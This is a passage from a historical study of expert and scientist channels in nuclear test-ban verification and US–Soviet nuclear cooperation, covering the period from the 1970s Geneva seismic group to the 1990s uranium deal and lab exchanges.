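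The system they designed had two levels of data. For Level I, staff at each station would measure every signal they detected, recording properties such as its arrival time, strength and frequency. They would take eight measurements for a weak event and 52 for a strong one. Level II was the recorded waveform, which takes up far more space, so stations would send it only when a government found an event interesting and requested it. Level I data would travel over the network that the world's weather services already used to exchange observations. International data centres would then work out when and where each event had happened and send the results to every participating state. The group wanted more than 50 stations, close to the 50 to 100 considered sufficient in a 1969 study from a Stockholm institute.

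The Canadian delegate's reports show how national positions entered these technical discussions. Basham (1977), in *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, noted that the Soviet expert wanted each state to decide for itself whether an event had been a bomb, and expected the Americans and British to hold the same view. The Swedes conceded the point in private but pressed in formal sessions for international centres to collect as much evidence as possible. The Finns and Norwegians seemed to imagine a super-centre that would verify events on its own.

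Getting data out of the Soviet Union was awkward too. John Filson, an American, was hoping to obtain some Soviet records, so he proposed half seriously that everyone send seismograms to Basham, who could measure the background noise at all stations in the same way. The Soviet expert answered that this would be far too much work for Basham.

The Americans in particular did not want the group to discuss how to calculate a bomb's yield from its seismic magnitude, the subject that had divided the experts in 1959. The group moved it to an appendix, which Dahlman was to draft. By the summer of 1977 he had removed every figure and table, along with a section on how the calculation differed between the American and Soviet test sites. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun to negotiate a complete test ban among themselves, and Basham (1977), in *Report of the fourth meeting of the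 Ad Hoc Group*, thought Dahlman had made the cuts because the Swedes had decided not to press anything controversial during those talks. Progress in the political talks thus made the experts more cautious.

The Soviet Union also insisted on more than one international data centre, including one on its own territory. Several delegates said that one centre was enough on scientific grounds, and the Dutch delegate added that political requirements were outside the group's remit. The Soviet experts pointed out that the weather network had three main nodes. The group eventually recommended several centres for "a reliability acceptable to all", and nobody objected further. Norway wanted results from a trial of the system before the end of 1978, while the Soviet Union proposed delaying the trial until a test-ban treaty was in force. The group postponed the details.

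Basham did not expect the group's first report to surprise any seismologist. He was tempted to call its most important achievement "visibility": two dozen experts from East, West and the non-aligned countries had talked for two years and reached a common view.

### After the three-power talks ended

The three powers negotiated apart from the Geneva conference, which annoyed some of its members. When the powers reported to the conference, then called the Committee on Disarmament, on 31 July 1979, one delegation asked for the key elements they had already agreed on, so that everyone could work on a treaty. The conference renewed the group's mandate on 7 August. The three powers suspended their talks in 1980 without agreeing on a treaty.

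The suspension had no visible effect on the group's calendar. It met twice a year from 1980 to 1983 and again in early 1984. All three powers sent experts to the July 1980 session. The Committee on Disarmament (1980) recorded that the group divided its work at that session among five study groups. Three of these had one leader from each side of the Cold War: a Canadian with an East German, a Czechoslovak with a West German, and a Norwegian with a Bulgarian.

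In July 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not resume the negotiations. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* reported the same year that the American and British governments argued nobody could reliably detect and identify underground explosions below a certain size. The group opened its next session in Geneva on 9 August.

The group worked more slowly than planned. In July 1980 the members thought they needed two or three more sessions and would report in the second half of 1981. They took seven and finished in March 1984. The loss of a political deadline may have contributed to the delay, although they also had more than 200 national studies to review.

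The third report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984) shows that the experts had done substantial work but the system still had gaps. They had run two trial exchanges of Level I data with many countries and a heavier one among five, and had persuaded the World Meteorological Organization to open its network to regular seismic traffic from December 1983. But most good stations were in the northern hemisphere, and the group had hardly any experience of sending data from Africa, South America or Antarctica. Many stations still recorded on paper or film, and extracting the measurements by hand took a lot of work. The group first called for a full test of the system in 1978 and was still calling for one in 1984.

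### Three technical tests

The group ran three worldwide tests, each called a GSETT (Group of Scientific Experts Technical Test).

| Test | When | Data exchanged | Where analysts worked on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 1984 | Level I, mainly over the weather services' network | Experimental centres, in a simple form of the multi-centre design |
| GSETT-2 | 1991 | Level I and Level II, over high-speed links | Four experimental centres: Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
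| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to February 2000 | Seismic data at first, later also underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactivity | One prototype centre in Arlington |

The Soviet Union had wanted any test of the system to wait for a treaty, but the first two went ahead without one. The modest plan for 1984 concentrated on whether Level I messages would get through the weather network. It could show less about how well the system would recognise a hidden explosion, because analysts often need the waveform to do that.

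The main change in the second test was the addition of waveforms. Console attributes the limits of the early trials to the technology of the late 1970s, when stations sent their bulletins by telex at 80 bits a second. By 1991 participants could send waveforms by satellite, and they exchanged 3.1 megabytes of data a day. Soviet support probably helped too. In August 1986 the Soviet government, by then under Mikhail Gorbachev, formally proposed exchanging Level II (waveform) data, and in 1987 the group presented a new design with several linked data centres. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the group was still working under its 1979 mandate in the summer of 1991, so it had made these changes without governments having to agree on new terms of reference.

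For the third test, the group gave up on having several equal centres. The reason may have been technical, since four centres analysing the same signals have to reconcile their results. But a political reason seems at least as likely. Delegates had said in 1977 that one centre would be enough, and the design changed only after the Soviet Union, which had insisted on several, ceased to exist at the end of 1991.

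In August 1994 the group planned for 58 primary stations and 93 auxiliary ones, with further data from national centres. More than 50 countries took part by running stations, supplying data or sending staff to Arlington. The prototype centre eventually received data from more than 200 facilities, and its reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events, or roughly 50 a day. Console calls the centre a success. As a member of the group he has an interest in saying so, but he also reports that two earthquake agencies outside the project used its bulletins to improve their own.

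### From the tests to the treaty

Formal negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began at the Geneva conference in January 1994. The Cold War was over, and the United States and Russia had stopped testing. By 25 March the negotiators had the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994), which covered seismic monitoring and the plans for GSETT-3. Diplomats and seismologists then worked in parallel until the summer of 1996, when the group held its last session. The treaty opened for signature that September.

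The treaty's International Monitoring System has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, close to the group's 1994 plan. Its other three networks, which detect sound in the oceans, sound in the atmosphere and radioactivity in the air, follow the seismic model. One centre in Vienna processes the data, but the treaty leaves the final judgement about what an event was to the member states, as the Soviet expert had asked in 1977.

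The equipment and the people moved to Vienna as well. The prototype centre kept running until February 2000, and its engineers finished transferring the software early in 2002. Many members of the group joined the new organisation's staff or returned as delegates. Frode Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary, was a task leader in the new organisation's verification working group from 1997 to 2016, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic research institute where he worked. The seismologists' group was official, but it had influence through its members in the way Jones describes for unofficial dialogues.

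The treaty still cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, all of which had nuclear reactors when diplomats drew up the list. Until then, a preparatory commission runs the monitoring system. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Doubts about verification played some part in the Senate's vote, but most of the missing ratifications have more to do with rivalries between states, which seismic monitoring cannot resolve.

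### Did the group take the place of negotiation?

The group needed the conference's approval for each new session, and the conference decided by consensus, so any of the three nuclear powers could have stopped the meetings by objecting. None did, even in 1982. A sceptic might say they had no reason to object, because the group committed them to nothing.

The conference papers largely support this. The disclaimer was there from the beginning, and Basham also reported an understanding that a government could offer its stations for study without promising to connect them. He added that someone had repeated this in February 1977 for the benefit of the Eastern bloc delegations.

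One could further argue that the group served as a substitute for negotiation. Suppose a government did not want a test ban but was under pressure to agree to one, such as the United Nations General Assembly's 1975 call for the Geneva conference to give a ban the highest priority. The government could send a few seismologists to Geneva and cite them as proof of good faith. While they studied verification, it could also say that verification was an unsolved problem. Because research always leaves more to study, the government could put off a decision indefinitely.

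In 1982, the American and British governments rejected a test ban because, they said, nobody could verify it, while sending experts to a group that was designing a verification system. The group could not contradict them because its mandate forbade it to say whether the system would be adequate. This restriction made the group acceptable to everyone, but it also prevented the group from addressing the most important question in the public debate.

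The argument is less convincing as an account of the group as a whole. Sweden and Norway did much of the work, and they wanted a ban. In its foreword to NORSAR's *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1993), the Norwegian foreign ministry stressed its consistent support for the group. Taking part also required staff and money. Basham estimated that even a modest exchange would require two person-years and $60,000 a year from Canada. The great powers also stayed interested after they began to negotiate in earnest, which would be surprising if they had wanted only a substitute. The United States hosted the prototype centre, and the group's largest test began in the middle of the negotiations.

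There is also no sign that the three powers would have resumed talks sooner without the group. They had failed to agree on a complete ban for many years before 1976, when they had no such group to use as an excuse. The sceptic is probably right about why the nuclear powers tolerated the experts, but by doing so they gave the countries that did want a ban twenty years to prepare for one.

### The four tests

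The group has the best record of continuity of any channel so far. It met throughout 1980 to 1993, when the great powers were not negotiating a complete ban, and dated session reports prove this without relying on members' memories. The messages it passed to governments are equally well documented, but their content was limited. The experts reported to the conference after every session, so governments knew what seismology could do, but they never received a joint opinion on whether it was enough.

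Comparing the plans for GSETT-3 with the treaty shows what the group achieved technically. It had two decades to work and could correct its design after each trial, before any government had to rely on it. The Geneva experts of 1958 had only seven weeks, and their control system was never built.

The group's effect on policy is harder to establish. The end of the Cold War explains the negotiations of 1994 well enough, and the group did not bring them about. It probably shortened them, because diplomats could take over a monitoring system that was nearly ready instead of designing one from scratch. The negotiations took less than three years. Nobody can say how long they would have taken without the group's work, but the arguments over control posts and inspections after 1958 suggest that they could have taken much longer.

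## Scientists' academies and joint test-site monitoring, 1980–1990

The three nuclear powers broke off their test-ban talks in 1980 as relations worsened on every subject. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and a few weeks later the Soviet government banished Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and its best-known domestic critic, to Gorky. In March 1980 Physics Today reported that the State Department was deferring all high-level exchanges and that few scientific visits were still taking place. American scientists had to decide whether to cut their own contacts.

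The US National Academy of Sciences had run exchanges with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for 21 years. In February 1980 its council voted 10 to 3 to suspend all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months, in protest at Sakharov's exile. According to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980), this immediately stopped a conference on laser beams in Arizona to which 15 Soviet scientists had been invited. The council left individual visits to the conscience of the people involved. It later extended the suspension until 1985.

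### The committee that the boycott spared

Three months after the vote, the American academy set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) to talk to Soviet scientists about nuclear weapons. Marvin Goldberger, the president of the California Institute of Technology, chaired the 16-member committee. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* says the committee was set up because a channel was needed while the two governments were not discussing these subjects. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the academies' own history, adds that the council thought arms control important enough to exempt from its boycott.

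A Communist Party file in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016), an online collection of Soviet documents, records the Soviet response to the American proposal for talks, made in June 1980 and repeated in August. The Soviet Academy told the Central Committee that the American academy's foreign secretary saw the talks as one way to restore the meetings the Americans had broken off. On 16 December, five Central Committee secretaries voted for preliminary talks. They told the Soviet Academy to clear the delegation's membership and instructions with the Party's science department and the foreign ministry, then submit both for approval.

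As with Pugwash twenty years earlier, Party control restricted the Soviet members but probably also gave them an audience at home. The secretaries sent a copy of their decision to Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko.

The two groups held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first full meeting in January 1982, and had met 30 times by 2004. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who later led the Soviet group, recalled that CISAC met twice a year. Official talks on nuclear missiles began in late 1981, collapsed at the end of 1983 and did not resume until March 1985. Although the American academy was willing to discuss missiles, the boycott continued in other fields, and the academy would not hold a joint workshop on experimental psychology. UPI (1984) reported that in May 1984, while Sakharov was on hunger strike, the academy's president refused to discuss a new exchange agreement.

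The boycott also weakened the academy's ability to help Sakharov. By 1985 its council had concluded that contacts with the Soviet Academy were too weak for appeals for persecuted scientists to have any effect. The academy restored the full programme while Sakharov was still in exile.

It is hard to say what CISAC's early meetings changed. Frank von Hippel claims in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that CISAC's discussions in early 1983 helped persuade the Soviet government to stop testing anti-satellite weapons that August. He adds that a draft treaty Moscow presented at the United Nations that month owed a good deal to a model treaty by two Americans, one of them CISAC member Richard Garwin. Von Hippel, an American physicist, chaired the Federation of American Scientists in 1983, but he first met Velikhov that summer, after the CISAC discussions, so he was probably repeating what others had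 told him.

CISAC's clearest result was the contacts it gave Velikhov. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov* (1997), he said that all his experience with the United States began there. After President Reagan announced his plan for missile defences in space in March 1983, Velikhov founded a committee of Soviet scientists, which asked American scientists in an open letter whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it had not. Although it had joined the partial boycott, it sent von Hippel and three others to the Soviet Union that November.

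### Three stations in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, with Velikhov as a close adviser. On 6 August he suspended Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan declined. That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private group might set up instruments to monitor Soviet testing. The fullest account of what followed is *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), by von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, who all took part. The project needed permission from one government or the other at almost every step, although they quote Velikhov as saying, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it."

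Three Western proposals already existed. Parliamentarians Global Action, an international group of legislators, wanted to monitor a US-Soviet test moratorium. Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey hoped to expand an agreement with the Soviet Academy. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, wanted private scientists to monitor both countries' test sites. He wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev, learned that the Soviet foreign ministry found his idea unacceptable, and was ready to give up. A colleague of von Hippel's advised Cochran to try the Soviet Academy instead, and in March 1986 a delegation from the Academy responded favorably to the idea.

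In April von Hippel and the legislators visited the Soviet foreign minister and exchanged polite statements with him. Von Hippel then took the legislators to Velikhov, who immediately asked whether they had any good ideas. They agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the next month.

Cochran presented his plan at the workshop on 22 May. It won because NRDC could commit immediately, while the other two proposals depended on the American government. Velikhov obtained his government's approval within days and signed an agreement with NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, on 28 May. The final project used Evernden's design for the monitoring system, and its scientific director was the seismologist Charles Archambeau, whom the legislators had recruited.

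The agreement gave the project only a month to start. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, recounts that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an American export licence in just over a week. Seismologists from the University of California reached Moscow on 4 July with equipment, most of which they had lent to the project themselves. Five days later they and their Soviet colleagues set up the first station, at Karkaralinsk, and by the end of August there were two more, at Bayanaul and Karasu. All three were about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

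The first instruments were on the surface, where wind and other disturbances shake the ground, so Soviet crews drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep. In early 1987 the teams began installing high-frequency seismometers in them. A small explosion can stand out at high frequencies even when an earthquake hides it at lower frequencies. In September 1979, for instance, a Norwegian station had detected a Soviet test of only half a kiloton at frequencies above those seismologists normally used for earthquakes.

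Cochran cited a study by Evernden, Archambeau and a colleague estimating that 40 such stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if a cheat muffled the explosion in a cavity. In 1958 the Geneva experts had wanted at least 160 posts worldwide for a less demanding task. The first data from Kazakhstan agreed with the study's assumptions about how well high-frequency waves travel, though three stations could hardly prove that the whole network would work.

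### What each government allowed

The American government helped equipment leave the country but made it difficult for Soviet scientists to enter. The Natural Resources Defense Council's (NRDC) *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) acknowledged quiet help from inside the administration, while Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, criticised the project in public. Under the agreement, three more stations were to be built around the Nevada Test Site. NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose the sites in September 1986. The administration delayed their visas, then refused to let them visit the proposed sites unless they first watched a nuclear explosion in Nevada and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American method of measuring yields.

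Moscow would not agree to this, because the administration was pressing it to accept CORRTEX as a condition for ratifying an existing treaty. The Soviet seismologists could therefore stay only seven days. They met the Americans in California and used slides, rock samples and geological maps to choose three sites. In 1987 Cochran complained that Americans had more freedom to do research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists had in the United States. The administration later relented, and Soviet seismologists worked in Nevada in April 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*, the scientists planned to set off up to 15 tons of TNT and record the waves at the stations. The two teams had carried out similar blasts in Kazakhstan the previous September.

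When the Soviet government resumed testing on 26 February 1987, it insisted that the monitoring stations shut down for each test. A military officer flew in a few days beforehand to seal the equipment, and an official was supposed to return the day after to unseal it. Because it was hard to get the teams back to each station, the instruments were off about half the time that spring.

Cochran replied that the project aimed to show that monitors could confirm the absence of secret tests, and that NRDC now received advance notice of Soviet tests. His argument holds for a complete ban, which would permit no tests, but not for a treaty that limits their size, because monitors would then have to measure the explosions that the Soviet government had excluded from monitoring.

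### Why the same bomb looked bigger in Kazakhstan

Such a limit already existed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a maximum of 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified it but observed it, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain the calculation behind the charge. It converted magnitude *M* into yield *Y* with a formula like those of 1959, but with one more term:

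*M* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y* + a correction for the test site

American experts had derived *a* and *b* from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and the government kept the exact values secret. Both test sites lie over unusually hot rock in the upper mantle, which weakens seismic waves. The rock beneath the Kazakh site weakens them much less, so a bomb of the same size registers a higher magnitude there. Applying the Nevada formula without a large enough correction therefore overestimates Soviet yields.

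A small error in magnitude causes a large error in estimated yield. If the magnitude is too high by Δ*M*, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10 to the power Δ*M*/*b*. Suppose *b* is 0.75, which lies between the slopes that the American and Soviet delegations used in 1959. A magnitude that is 0.3 too high then gives an exponent of 0.4 and an estimate about 2.5 times too large. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, which the treaty allowed, would appear to be about 375 kilotons.

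The American government had seen such an error in one of its own tests. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in a test called Longshot in Alaska, where the rock also transmits seismic waves well. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield. With the same slope of 0.75, this is a magnitude error of about 0.43.

Both sides of the American debate knew that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction, but they disagreed about its size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the charges of cheating to a failure to allow properly for differences between the US and Soviet test sites. Van der Vink and Paine report that, with the best correction, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed 150 kilotons, but no more than random measurement error would produce. Paine worked for NRDC when he wrote this, but Evernden, a government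 seismologist, reached much the same view.

The treaty required both countries, once they had ratified it, to exchange data on their test sites, including the yields of two explosions at each. Senators hesitated to ratify it because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough, but without ratification the United States did not get the data that would have improved the measurements. The two countries finally exchanged the data in June 1988.

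The stations in Kazakhstan offered a way round this because they could record American tests, though not Soviet ones. A wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the opposite direction, and the American government knew the yields of its own bombs. By comparing the magnitude of a Nevada test at the Kazakh stations with its magnitude at well-calibrated stations elsewhere, seismologists could work out how much the Kazakh rock weakened the signal and correct their estimates of Soviet yields. In April 1987 Cochran said that preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance. He was accepting an award for the project, but other seismologists were reaching the same conclusion from other data.

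### The Joint Verification Experiment

CORRTEX, the administration's preferred method, measures the explosion at close range, so distant rock does not affect the result. Technicians drill a second shaft a few metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave destroys the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. Soviet officials feared that such close access would help the Americans spy. They also argued that the method would fail if the host country cheated, because the visitors would depend on it for information about the rock and the bomb's position. If that information was wrong, the estimated yield could be off by a factor of two or more.

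In February 1987 Velikhov held a workshop in Moscow on CORRTEX and the seismic methods, and invited experts from the American weapons laboratories, who did not come. By that November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joint U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Tests to Aid in Verification* (1987), the governments themselves had agreed to carry out joint explosions the next year to calibrate their equipment. In this Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in September.

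The experiment showed that each country would let the other's specialists work right beside a nuclear explosion, which was far more intrusive than allowing seismometers 200 kilometres away. It provided less evidence about detecting cheating, since the host cooperated fully in both explosions. The governments completed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, and in September 1990 the Senate approved both treaties unanimously. By then the two countries had carried out about 500 tests since the 1974 limit took effect. The new rules made it easier to check a limit that both countries already said they were keeping. The Bush administration insisted on applying the rules for a period before it would consider a stricter limit.

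The American plan for the official experiment did not come from the scientists. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to a CORRTEX demonstration in April 1986, a month before NRDC signed its agreement. The private stations may still have accustomed Soviet officials to foreign instruments.

### A warhead in the Black Sea

The next joint project began with a mistaken Soviet technical claim. Gorbachev wanted a treaty to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships, but the Americans objected that nobody could tell them from conventional ones without an intrusive inspection. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), a conversation among the participants, the physicist Roald Sagdeev recalled a Soviet institute director's claim that neutrons from a warhead would make some of the argon in the air radioactive, and that an instrument could detect this argon in a ship's wake from miles away.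 Velikhov told Gorbachev about the method before anyone had checked the numbers, and according to von Hippel, Gorbachev announced it to the world. Several Soviet weapons scientists wrote to Gorbachev that the method could not work, but officials kept the letter from him.

Sagdeev and von Hippel set up a joint study of how to detect warheads, and in 1988 Cochran and Velikhov agreed to test detectors on a real one. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy lent them the cruiser *Slava* for a day, with a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launchers. The American gamma-ray detector worked, but only when it was right on top of the warhead. The Soviet scientists brought roughly six systems. One of them, a neutron detector on a helicopter, picked up neutrons from the plutonium at 70 metres. Another, from the institute that had misled Velikhov, failed.

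The experiment confirmed that inspectors could detect some warheads without boarding the ship, but not from miles away. The helicopter could detect only warheads containing plutonium, and Cochran doubted that it could find warheads on a submarine or deep inside an aircraft carrier. The two militaries had less to learn from the experiment, because their helicopters already flew over each other's ships to look for neutrons.

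The result had no clear influence on policy. During the visit, a Soviet arms negotiator told the Americans that the Soviet Union would remove the warheads from its surface ships, even without verification, if the United States did the same. Cochran passed the offer on to General Colin Powell, who, by Cochran's account, rejected it. Two years later, the two governments removed the warheads without verification, so they did not need the detector.

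### How much was Gorbachev's doing?

The strongest claim for the seismic project is that it influenced a vote in Congress. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, beginning in January 1987. NRDC said the project had led to this vote by convincing moderate members that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. Cochran also recalled that several moderate Democrats changed their position after he and others briefed them. The project also had a direct link to the vote through Paine, then a congressional aide, who had attended the Moscow workshop and worked on the measure.

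This is good evidence that the project reached Congress, though it comes from people who were lobbying for the measure. It is weaker evidence that the vote would have failed without the project, because the Soviet Union had by then gone a year without testing and a mass movement in the United States had been demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons since the early 1980s. The vote did not stop any tests, because House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure in October, days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland.

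In 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium that stopped tests until July 1993, allowed no more than 15 after that, and banned them from 1997 unless another country was still testing. Von Hippel and colleagues present this as the result of a six-year effort that began with the House vote. During those years, however, two Soviet tests also leaked radioactivity, which started a protest movement in Kazakhstan, and Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk site in 1991. Gorbachev announced a new moratorium that October, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed. The seismic stations had helped to weaken the argument that nobody could verify a ban, but by 1992 there was also much less reason to test.

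Gorbachev's decisions explain most of the openness on the Soviet side. Velikhov's committee and the Federation of American Scientists had been exchanging visits since 1983, but no American instruments went to Kazakhstan until Gorbachev was in power and had stopped testing. In August 1986 his government also offered to share seismic waveforms in the official expert group in Geneva, in which NRDC took no part. Cochran and von Hippel both think that Velikhov used the foreign visitors to help Gorbachev open up secret facilities and to show Gorbachev's opponents at home that the world supported him. Von Hippel suspects that his hosts also made use of his federation's name, which suggested that it represented all American scientists, although it had 5,000 members.

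The scientists still influenced the form the openness took. The Soviet foreign ministry had rejected Cochran's proposal, and it succeeded only because he could take it to the Academy and Velikhov could take it to Gorbachev. Without them, Gorbachev might well have shown his good faith in another way, but probably not so soon. Few expert channels have an adviser so close to a leader who already wants what the channel offers.

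| Channel | Continuity | Message transfer | Technical result | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISAC, from 1980 | Yes, through the boycott and the collapse of missile talks, though on the academies' and members' word for most dates | Likely on the Soviet side, which approved the delegation's instructions | A possible influence on the Soviet draft treaty on anti-satellite weapons | Claimed for the anti-satellite moratorium of 1983, not shown |
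| NRDC and Soviet Academy stations, 1986–1988 | Yes, while Washington refused to negotiate a full test ban, but with shutdowns for Soviet tests | Yes, to Gorbachev through Velikhov and to Congress through briefings | Data for correcting Soviet yields and designing a monitoring network | Soviet consent to foreign stations; a probable but unmeasured effect on the House vote |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Not tested: governments ran it as relations improved | Yes, as an official project | Trials of yield measurement at both test sites | Helped to prepare the ratification of two existing treaties |
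| Black Sea Experiment, 1989 | Not tested by a breakdown | Yes: a Soviet offer reached Powell, on Cochran's word | Detection of a plutonium warhead at 70 metres | None shown |

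## Cooperation between weapons laboratories, 1990–2014

American and Soviet weapons scientists worked at each other's test sites during the Joint Verification Experiment, and some of them wanted to continue. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, traces its cooperation with Russia to that experiment. The participants told the story in *Doomed to Cooperate*, two volumes edited by Siegfried Hecker, who directed the laboratory from 1986 to 1997. Reviewing the book in *The Era Of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, Roth (2016) notes that more than 100 Americans and Russians contributed and that few other first-hand accounts exist.

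In 1990 Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet weapons physicist, invited Americans to the secret cities where his colleagues worked. According to *Doomed to Cooperate*, a review in Physics Today, the hosts already had proposals for joint research when the visitors arrived. The American government took longer to persuade, and Hecker got permission from the Energy Secretary only in early December 1991, a few weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. In February 1992 the directors of the two main Russian weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and the two American directors went to Sarov and Snezhinsk.

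### Securing the Soviet stockpile

By then the Americans were less afraid of a Soviet attack than of theft. Hecker (2017), in a paper also called *Doomed to Cooperate*, wrote that the Soviet Union had left behind tens of thousands of weapons, more than a million kilograms of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and hundreds of thousands of nuclear workers. Many of those workers were no longer receiving regular pay.

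Much of the joint work concerned nuclear material protection (fences, locks and alarms), control (deciding who may handle the material and recording where it goes) and accounting (measuring how much there is, so that losses can be detected). Because an employee with a pass can get past a fence and crude measurements can miss a theft, the laboratories combined alarms and access controls with instruments that measure radiation through the wall of a container, so that staff can check the contents without opening it. They also worked together on weapon safety and basic physics, partly to keep Russian designers from selling their skills abroad.

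It is hard to say how many thefts this prevented. Thieves took small amounts of Russian material in the early 1990s, but nobody has shown that enough for a bomb ever reached a buyer. American equipment may be part of the reason, along with Russian guards and the economic recovery that allowed the Russian state to pay its nuclear workers again.

The exchanges lasted about two decades. In 2012 Russia declined to renew the aid agreement that covered much of the security work, and a narrower one replaced it in 2013. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the US Energy Department suspended most contacts between the laboratories. At the end of the year Russia told the United States that it would stop most joint work on securing its nuclear material, although the scientists still had work to do.

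### A uranium bargain

The best-documented success of these years began with a conversation at a workshop. From 1990 to 1993, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Federation of American Scientists and a young Soviet foreign ministry official ran workshops on what to do with surplus warheads. Von Hippel and colleagues, who helped run them, recount that in Washington in October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist who had written a book on uranium markets, approached Mikhailov, by then a deputy minister of atomic energy.

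Uranium for weapons is about 90 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while reactor fuel needs only 4 to 5 per cent. Neff proposed diluting weapons uranium into reactor fuel and selling it to power companies. A ton of weapons uranium contains enough uranium-235 for about 20 tons of fuel. Moscow would earn money it badly needed, and the diluted uranium would be useless for a bomb unless someone enriched it again. Mikhailov thought this made sense. Neff published the idea in the New York Times on 24 October, as Columbia University's *Origin of the Agreement* records.

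*Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004) gives an account of the uranium negotiations from inside the State Department. American officials drew up a proposal in the summer of 1992, negotiators initialled an agreement in August, and Mikhailov signed it in February 1993. The six-page agreement committed Russia to convert 500 tons of weapons uranium over 20 years, at 10 tons a year for the first five years and 30 tons a year after that.

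American trade law almost prevented this. The Soviet Union had been selling uranium in the United States for up to 70 per cent less than domestic producers charged, and in November 1991 the producers and a union of enrichment workers filed a complaint. In June 1992 the Commerce Department began requiring a deposit of 116 per cent of the value of any Russian uranium, which effectively stopped imports.

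A settlement that October exempted uranium from weapons, but only for part of its value. The industry treats reactor fuel as two products, natural uranium and the service of enriching it. The settlement let in the enrichment, worth about two-thirds of the total, but in practice kept out the natural uranium. When deliveries began in 1995, Russia therefore received only two-thirds of what its fuel was worth, and its prime minister eventually complained. Congress solved the problem in 1996 by letting Russia sell the natural uranium under a quota that grew each year.

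The agreement also helped to disarm Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet warheads and wanted compensation for the uranium in them. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to supply Ukraine with reactor fuel, and Russia repaid the advance in diluted uranium. Timbie considers this arrangement, together with security assurances and help with dismantling, crucial to Ukraine's decision to give up the weapons.

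The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013. By then Russia had diluted uranium from about 20,000 warheads and earned roughly $17 billion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC 2014) reported that the fuel had recently supplied about a tenth of American electricity, and credited Neff with the idea. Its judgement carries more weight than the organisers' because it had no part in the workshops.

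Negotiators initialled an agreement within ten months of Neff's proposal, and it closely resembled what he had suggested. None of the earlier channels has such a short and well-documented path from idea to policy. But someone else might well have thought of the scheme, since the Soviet ministry was already selling uranium in America and both governments had good reasons to want the material gone. The two governments were also getting on well at the time, and it took officials years of work to carry out the plan.

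### A narrower programme with China

China's weapons scientists had also been looking for American contacts. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, gives most of the credit to Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to the weapons programme, who first visited Los Alamos in 1978. In June 1990 Yang arranged for five Americans, three of whom worked on foreign intelligence, to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely.

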